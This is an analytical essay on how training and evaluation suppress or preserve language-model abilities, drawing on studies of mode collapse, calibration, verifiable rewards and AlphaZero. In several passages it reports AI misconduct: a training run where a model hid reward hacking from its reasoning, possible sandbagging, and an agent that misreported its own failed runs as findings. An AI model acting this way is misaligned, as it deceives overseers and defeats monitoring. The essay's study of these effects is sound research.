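In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter to measure the gap between what users engage with and what they prefer on reflection. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

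Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24). In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this algorithm. So for political tweets, at least, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

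When Milli and colleagues reranked the same tweets by people's stated preferences, the result was less angry and less partisan, mostly because the reranking removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. The study had only about 20 tweets per person to rerank, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might do better. Still, people can want things on reflection that aren't particularly good for them or for anyone else.

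Asking people what they want helps when they already know the answer on reflection, as in the chips example, but it helps less with an ability they cannot recognize. Someone with vertigo who has never heard of the Epley maneuver may reflect for ten minutes and still prefer antihistamines.

### How far the comparison with language models holds

Exposure bias can affect language models too. In much preference training, the model writes the answers that the reward model scores, so an answer it rarely writes rarely gets a score. Suppose a model recommends the head turns in 3% of its answers to a question about vertigo. If it writes eight answers, there is a 78% chance that none of them recommends the head turns, and then the reward model cannot reward that advice, even if it would have scored it highly.

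Developers can explore more easily than a video site can, because they can have a model write hundreds of unusual answers and show them only to paid raters. They can also write the missing answer themselves, if they know about it.

Music Lab resembles the way customers choose a model more than the way Arena's voters choose an answer. Arena's voters can't see how other people voted on the same answers, so they resemble Music Lab's independent group. A customer who opens the leaderboard and tries only the top three models is closer to a visitor reading a list of songs sorted by downloads. A few lucky early votes could therefore bring a model more customers, though later voters still wouldn't know its name when they voted.

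A recommender has limited screen space, so showing a popular song can mean leaving out an unpopular one. A language model has less need to drop an unpopular ability, because it can serve many tastes at once. It can explain the head turns in clinical detail to a physiotherapist and in plain words to a patient. Recommenders also adapt to individuals, but they usually need a history of clicks, whereas a chatbot can respond to a single sentence about who is asking. This flexibility mostly helps people who know what to ask for, and a patient who has never heard of the head turns will probably get the default answer.

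A recommender can suppress a song without damaging it. If nobody plays the song for ten years, it stays in the catalog unchanged, and anyone who searches for the title hears what the band recorded. Recommendations may affect which songs people record next, since bands that nobody hears may give up, and Chaney and colleagues note that Netflix and Amazon already use viewing data to decide what to produce. But a click on one song never changes the sound of another, whereas preference training changes the weights that a model uses for everything it does, so a reward for one answer can also affect abilities that no rater has seen.

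## What happens inside the model to abilities that go unrewarded

Training can make a model stop recommending the head turns without damaging its ability to describe them. In the earlier calculation, a preference for familiar text cut that recommendation from 50% of answers to about 3%. Which of the two treatments the model recommends is settled near the start of its answer, perhaps at a single word. If training makes "antihistamine" 33 times as likely at that point, relative to the alternative, that accounts for the whole drop. The weights that encode which way to turn the head and how long to wait can stay the same. A user who typed the first line of the answer, "Sit on the bed and turn your head," might then get correct instructions for the rest of the maneuver.

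Training could also do more damage than this, and researchers have mostly studied the question by trying to bring the missing behavior back.

### Old skills under new training

Some of the clearest evidence comes from very small models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) taught a model to count particular letters in a string, then trained it further to count only the b's. In one version of this further training, every string had one more b than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one. A model with little earlier practice counting b's seems to have done this, because it failed on strings where the trick didn't work.

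When the researchers asked this model to count a's, it answered incorrectly, as if it had lost the skill. But deleting 5 to 15 of its neurons restored the skill, though it made the model worse at the new task. The researchers could also read the correct number of a's from the model's intermediate calculations. They call the added part a "wrapper," a small change that alters how the model uses a skill but leaves the skill in place.

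They next tried to remove a skill deliberately. The researchers took small models that could write simple stories with plot twists and trained them further to avoid twists. They then trained these models on twists again and compared them with a model that had never learned to write twists. The table gives the share of stories that contained a twist in one of these comparisons.

| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
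|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that had learned twists, then learned to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Model that had never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models wrote twists equally rarely at the start. The first relearned them faster, so by Lee and colleagues' measure it had kept some of the ability. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. With so few stories, the gap between 56% and 31% could be luck. But the researchers tried three ways of removing twists at two training speeds, and all six resulting models wrote twists more often than the second model after 30 steps and after 300.

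These models learned from examples rather than from anyone's preferences. Their learning rate was also low, at a tenth or a hundredth of the original. At the higher rate, the old counting skill became harder to detect in some versions. Training for longer or at a high learning rate might therefore destroy skills that training at a low rate only hides.

### Asking for what the model leaves out

Most tests of recovery in large models involve mode collapse, in which a model's answers narrow to a few common ones. This is relevant to unrecognized abilities because an unusual method is a less common answer, so it may disappear too.

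*Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model for several answers and the probability of each. The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives the most likely joke, but a model asked for a range of jokes with probabilities gives the most likely range, which contains different jokes. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. It recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity without retraining or loss of factual accuracy, and more capable models gained more.

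The variety that came back had only been suppressed. The remaining third may be gone, or a better prompt might recover some of it. Someone with vertigo could use the same method by asking for five treatments with probabilities, without having heard of the Epley maneuver. Most other ways of eliciting an ability work only if the user already suspects it exists.

Asking for the probabilities may not be necessary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* and found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the valid answers. They also found that different models did best on different questions. On a collection of real users' prompts, the best of 18 models got 23.8% of the score that an ideal set of 50 answers would get. Picking the best model for each question would have raised this to 33.0%. An answer that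 one model suppresses may therefore be easy to get from another.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that the tests of verbalized sampling mostly covered variety that models had already learned from their training text. The method can show that a model still has an ability, but it probably can't add one the model never learned.

Other researchers have recovered less. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time," and an AI judge labeled each story's location, genre and six other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while the reverse was true of instruction-tuned models. Asking for several stories at once narrowed the gap but did not close it.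 Springer and colleagues think that larger models fit the narrow set of instruction-tuning examples more closely, and they found that adding more examples made the stories more alike.

Brief retraining on human answers can also bring variety back. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes four small models that answered opinion surveys. For three of them, two of the model's answers to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers. After the researchers trained the models on real survey answers, the ratio was close to 1 for all four. But the new examples contained the missing answers, so the models may have learned them from scratch.

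Making a model's word choices more random works less well. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, and it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Across 14 models, they found that sensible next words are scattered among nonsensical ones in the model's ranking, so extra randomness brings in both. A filter can remove the nonsense, but it also removes good options, and the losses multiply over a long answer. If a filter drops 10% of the good continuations at each of 20 points, only 12% of the good answers remain possible. A model could therefore have an ability that never appears in thousands of random samples.

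Researchers can also recover variety by changing the weights directly. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) looked in six open models for weights that mattered for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for ones such as "Be precise," and strengthened them without retraining. They then had 720 people rate the output. When the task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, raters judged the altered models' ideas more original, by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and more surprising, but less useful. Strengthening existing weights adds no new knowledge, so the models already had what they needed to produce these ideas.

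*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead copies some of the base model's layers back into the trained model. This restores much of the variety while keeping most answers correct, even when used with verbalized sampling. It is weaker evidence of suppression, though, because the copied layers could bring back something the trained model had lost.

### Confidence and the option of not answering

Calibration, meaning confidence that matches accuracy, is a good test case for abilities that users can't see. If a calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. Anyone with an answer key can measure this, but a user who reads a single answer can't, because that answer is either right or wrong.

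An early measurement suggested that training a base model further damages its calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. After further training, which included training on human preferences, the average difference was 7.4 points.

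Preference training may have suppressed GPT-4's calibration without destroying it. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that an older model was also overconfident after preference training, and that simply dividing its scores for the possible answers by 2.5 largely fixed the problem. On a question with two options, this turns 97% confidence into 80%. The older model still gave higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be right, but exaggerated the difference. This suggests that training had not destroyed its calibration.

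Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) shows why this can become less informative after training. It tested Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 200 questions that tend to attract false answers, asking each one ten times. Grouped by shared wording, the base version's ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the trained version's into 3.6. The trained version gave ten similar answers to 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base version. If a model almost always repeats itself, its consistency is weak evidence that it is right. But the base version may often have given the same answer in different words, which this method could put in separate groups.

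A model may guess even when it has a good estimate of its own accuracy. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models that learn to predict text well should make some false statements even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that guessing persists because of later training and testing.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost k points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the most influential benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few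 separate tests for hallucination would leave the main incentive in place. Human raters also encourage guessing. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusing to answer lowered a response's rating more than factual errors did.

Despite this pressure, leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In fall 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%. If two models with these rates each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, the first gives about 24 false answers and the second gives one or two. About 72% of the first model's answers are then right, compared with about 97% of the second's. Users who don't check the answers would have trouble noticing this difference.

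The market has therefore not eliminated abstention, but customers don't necessarily reward it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), only selected users had access to Argon at the end of September, so its low rate reflects Google's decisions more than customers' choices. Artificial Analysis also attributes part of Argon's improvement on the firm's general index to fewer hallucinations. A developer can thus benefit from an ability that users overlook if somebody else tests for it. The 59% figure also doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has lost the ability to abstain, since other instructions might make it guess less.

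### What a student model inherits

An ability that a model suppresses can be lost when a new model learns from its answers, because the new model learns only what those answers express. Selecting among the answers makes this much worse. A developer might have the older model answer each question eight times and keep only the answer that a reward model scores highest. If the reward model always scores antihistamines higher than the head turns, an answer recommending the head turns is kept only when all eight do. Even if the older model recommended them half the time, this would happen in only 0.4% of cases.

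In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety models' answers lose at each stage of training. They used 13 models from Olmo 3, an open family whose developers released a version from every stage. Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, 16 times per prompt, and the researchers measured how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning. The table shows average changes in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100%.

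| Olmo 3 version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models and lost most of its diversity during this stage, before any preference training. The Instruct version started from the Think version after that stage and learned from examples by a wider range of models. This restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but preference training then removed much of it. Both versions ended up with about the same diversity, so broader examples may only delay the loss.

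This makes preference training look less important than the typicality-bias theory suggests, at least for Olmo 3. As in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, however, earlier raters may have indirectly influenced the example answers. Much of Olmo 3's preference data also came from AI models, so the figures don't directly measure the effect of human raters.

Some of the narrowing was an improvement, since a model that stops making a variety of mistakes becomes less diverse. The Think version solved grade-school math problems in 93% of attempts, compared with 56% for the base model. Correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity in one set of programming problems, but 83% in a test of following instructions. With 16 attempts at each math problem, all the models solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once, so the base model already had the ability and training mostly made it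 reliable.

Narrowing does more harm when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. On questions about common misconceptions, every model was less accurate when the most frequent of 16 answers was used than when a single answer was used. Similarly, asking the vertigo question repeatedly and taking the most frequent answer would favor the antihistamines.

Turning off the Think version's written reasoning lowered its accuracy on hard tasks but didn't restore its variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that users can't undo it when they ask a question, but this is too strong. They tried only one such change, and *Verbalized Sampling* recovered a good deal of variety with a different prompt.

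The Olmo 3 results also don't show that a student model lacks what its teachers left out. All the versions started from a base model trained on trillions of words, and later training may only have suppressed some of what it had learned. Lee and colleagues' method of removing dangerous knowledge provides better evidence of loss, but it deliberately damages the weights, which ordinary distillation doesn't do.

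### Abilities that nobody has looked for

An ability can survive training because the model doesn't use it there. Raters can't mark down an answer that the model never gives, and training mostly adjusts the weights behind the answers the model does give. If no training question concerns positional vertigo, knowledge of the head turns may remain intact. That knowledge could still erode if training reuses the same weights for something else.

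An unrewarded ability can also persist if it shares weights with a skill that raters reward. Schapiro and colleagues found evidence that a model's originality and its factual reasoning depend partly on the same weights, so training for accuracy might preserve some originality even if nobody is rating it. For the same reason, training against one could damage the other.

Some abilities appear only under unusual prompts. In September 2023, people discovered that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that completes text, could play chess about as well as a decent club player. They gave it the record of a game in standard chess notation and had it write the next move. The chat version of GPT-3.5 played much worse. Testers who only talk to a model in the usual way can easily miss such an ability. The two models had different training, so the comparison doesn't show that chat training suppressed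 the skill.

Discovery can also come late because nobody has built a test. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. As of October 2026, it still did better on that benchmark than all current models, according to Cheng. A developer who had chosen between Gemini 3.1 Pro and another candidate could have dropped the ability without knowing it was there. (In this case some people might have been glad, since a model that can control its written reasoning is harder to monitor.)

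A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, in which case a low score would be poor evidence that it lacks the ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers this possibility.

### A penalty on what the model wrote

An accident at Google shows that training can change what a model reveals more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

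According to figures Cheng quotes from Google's report, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 it took at the start, it took 126 at the end. It mentioned 89 of the first 100 but only 80 of the later 126, so the number it took silently quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have thought that reward hacking had dropped by more than half. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed about as common, so the penalty probably caused the change.

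Raters could have a similar effect on useful abilities. If they mark down a program because its explanation describes a strange method, the model may learn to explain the program more conventionally while still using the method. The ability would then survive, but people would be even less likely to learn to recognize it. This is most likely when something else rewards the method, such as a test the program must pass. The shortcuts in Google's run presumably persisted because they still scored highly. Raters who don't know what the head turns do give no extra reward for them, so penalizing any mention of them would probably also stop the model from recommending them.

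## Selection by outcomes that can be checked

An automatic score can preserve a useful ability, as it probably did with the shortcuts in Google's training run. A test can confirm that a strange-looking program works even when every programmer who reads the code would have picked a different one.

### Rewarding the result

Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It starts with a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a program with a set of tests. The model writes several attempts, say eight, and the computer scores each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In a common version, training then compares each score with the average for that problem. If one attempt in eight passes, the average is 0.125, so the passing attempt is 0.875 above it and each failed one is 0.125 below. The update makes the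 steps of the passing attempt more likely and those of the others slightly less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A check rewards an unusual method as much as a familiar one when both pass, because nobody has to like the attempts. It favors the unusual method only if that method passes more often. Suppose a model uses an unusual programming technique in 3% of its attempts, and these pass 90% of the time, compared with 60% for its usual technique. If the developer trains the model only on the passing attempts, the unusual technique makes up 4.4% of them. After ten rounds on new problems with the same pass rates, its share reaches 64%. If both techniques pass equally often, the share stays near 3% and the technique can disappear by chance. The surest way to prevent this loss is to include problems that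 only the unusual technique can solve.

This training has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

### Move 37

In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo made the best-known strange move by an AI system, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The move, the game's 37th, surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. A program that only imitated people would almost never have tried the move, but AlphaGo had also trained by playing against itself, which rewarded only winning.

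AlphaGo won the game, but one win is weak evidence that any one move was good. The strength of its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is better evidence that this kind of training works. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and reached a rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. On this scale, which Arena also uses for its scores, a player rated 3,900 would beat AlphaGo Zero about once in 1,600 games.

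Go players later learned to play more like the machines. For centuries, their moves had slowly been getting closer to those a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would choose, and the agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. *Computers and chess masters* describes research that found that the quality of players' decisions improved by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining the most. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the software, did not improve significantly, which makes it more likely that the software caused the improvement. People can therefore come to recognize an unfamiliar ability if they repeatedly see that it works.

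### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a related program, taught itself chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players don't have and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible lines of play before it moves. The researchers compared the lines it chose with lines it rejected, and searched for patterns in its internal activity that consistently separated the two. They kept a pattern only if an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked the corresponding idea but could learn it from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those patterns fitted human games just as well as AlphaZero's own.

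Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. A move counted as correct only if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
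| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero put a bishop where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defense of the enemy king, so White can later give up the queen and still stand better. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses.

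The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 ideas, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The study had no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have started to look for odd moves.

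The initial 25% shows that some of the best judges in the world, spending considerable time on each position, can overlook moves that a stronger player prefers. It doesn't mean that grandmasters usually miss good moves, because the researchers had selected the positions for novelty. Even after studying the solutions, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then picked another one. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), suggests that they trusted more familiar strategies. AlphaZero's training rewarded it for winning, so it didn't depend on their approval.

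### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a stricter check than a game. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version followed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The check didn't depend on whether specialists found the approach promising, or even readable.

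An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

Understanding the proof can take much longer. OpenAI also has a proof about the Yang–Mills equations, which describe forces between elementary particles. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that by November 12, physicists appointed by the company had affirmed the computer-checked version, but the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. A mathematician who read ten pages a day would need almost four months to finish it. Others can rely on the theorem in the meantime, but they can't easily reuse the proof's ideas until somebody understands them.

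Practical advice, unlike a theorem, is useful only if someone follows it. A model trained on patients' recoveries might recommend the head turns every time, but a patient who finds them silly could still buy antihistamines instead.

### When the tests are wrong or missing

A check that rarely makes mistakes can still do a lot of harm on hard problems. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and the tests wrongly pass 2% of the others. Only about a third of the passing attempts are then correct, so training mostly rewards incorrect ones. If the model instead solves the problem half the time, 98% of the passing attempts are correct. Wen and colleagues' programming model, which was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, learned to write wrong programs that were harder to catch. Developers can add tests, but they have to think of the cases that matter.

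Many tasks have no automatic check. METR recently included some of these in an update of its measurements of AI progress. Newsroom America reports that models tried to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI grades models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores each model by the share of an employee's requirements that its work meets, and only 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return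 an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In Epoch's next round of grading, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. A company choosing between the top two by their benchmark scores would have had almost no reason to prefer either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The sample of work is small, though. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, all from one organization, so another employer might see a different gap between the top two.

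### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. Models have improved rapidly on such tasks, but this may be weak evidence of how well they do work such as choosing a hypothesis or recognizing that an approach has failed.

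Their main evidence is an experiment they ran with a larger team. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

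The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some made by hand, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures were basic, and a second model from another company repeated nearly all of them on one of the questions. Agents also did poorly on a separate benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026). Nine agents each attempted 15 open problems from scientists in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and none of the 135 submissions met all three conditions.

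All this is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeated measurements of both kinds of task. Open-ended work is improving too. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI's work on freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best agent did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. If Epoch graded its two rounds alike, the Claude Fable line also gained 17 points in a month. Progress on checkable tasks may have been even faster, but these figures use different scales.

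A developer can directly reward an ability that users cannot recognize only when its outcomes can be checked. Otherwise, the developer has to find judges who can recognize the ability or help its current judges do so.

### Better judges and more time

Experts and lay raters can disagree strongly. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' first comparison of literary excerpts, trained readers picked the AI's writing about 30 percentage points less often than general readers did, and no test could show which group was right.

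General knowledge of a field may not be enough to judge research in it. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Authors who have spent months on a question can judge an answer to it much better, but grading took them days, so the study by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers.

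Recording an expert's standards once and reusing them takes less work. In *Into the Unknown*, scientists verified a list of requirements for each problem, and evaluating all the submissions then took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per submission. But a fixed list can miss a merit that nobody expected. For example, if the requirements for vertigo advice include "recommends a suitable drug," an answer that recommends the head turns instead would fail.

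The case for giving judges more time is weaker. None of these studies varied only the time, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* used only about five of their 20 minutes. The grandmasters took their time and still missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves. Their score rose by 22 points after they saw where such moves lead. Raters might therefore gain more from seeing an answer's consequences than from spending longer on the answer, although somebody has to be able to work out those consequences.

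### Criticism written by AI

An AI model can point out errors that a rater would otherwise miss. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), people preferred a model's criticism of faulty code to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. Its main drawback was that it sometimes invented errors. People working with the model caught about as many real errors as the model did alone, and reported fewer invented ones.

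The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. It was right about these papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents' reviewer could recognize good research.

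Finding an error is a different task from finding a hidden merit. A critic that looks only for faults may flag the head turns as unusual and note that the answer names no medicine. Developers could also have the critic give the best case for each answer, such as why the maneuver works, and cite a trial that the rater can look up. This might help raters recognize the maneuver, but Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that it could also make a bad answer sound convincing.

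### Asking again later

Some benefits become obvious if the developer waits. Google's long-term experiments took months of measurement and led it to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

A chatbot company could ask users a week later whether its advice solved their problem. Suppose 80% of people with vertigo have recovered by then if the model recommended the head turns, compared with 50% if it recommended antihistamines. About 40 replies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in 1,000 asks about vertigo and one in ten of those replies, the company needs about 400,000 users in each group, compared with 390 million in the earlier example based on overall retention.

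The company could find the difference without suspecting vertigo in advance, by sorting the replies into 1,000 topics and comparing the two versions on each. Because so many comparisons would produce some differences by chance, it would need stronger evidence, about 110 replies per group on vertigo, or 1.1 million users. The method would fail if people who recovered stopped replying, and it would require the company to keep records of sensitive conversations. The method also can't help with the contract clause, whose value may not appear for years. For vertigo, a week is short enough that the replies could guide the training of the next model.
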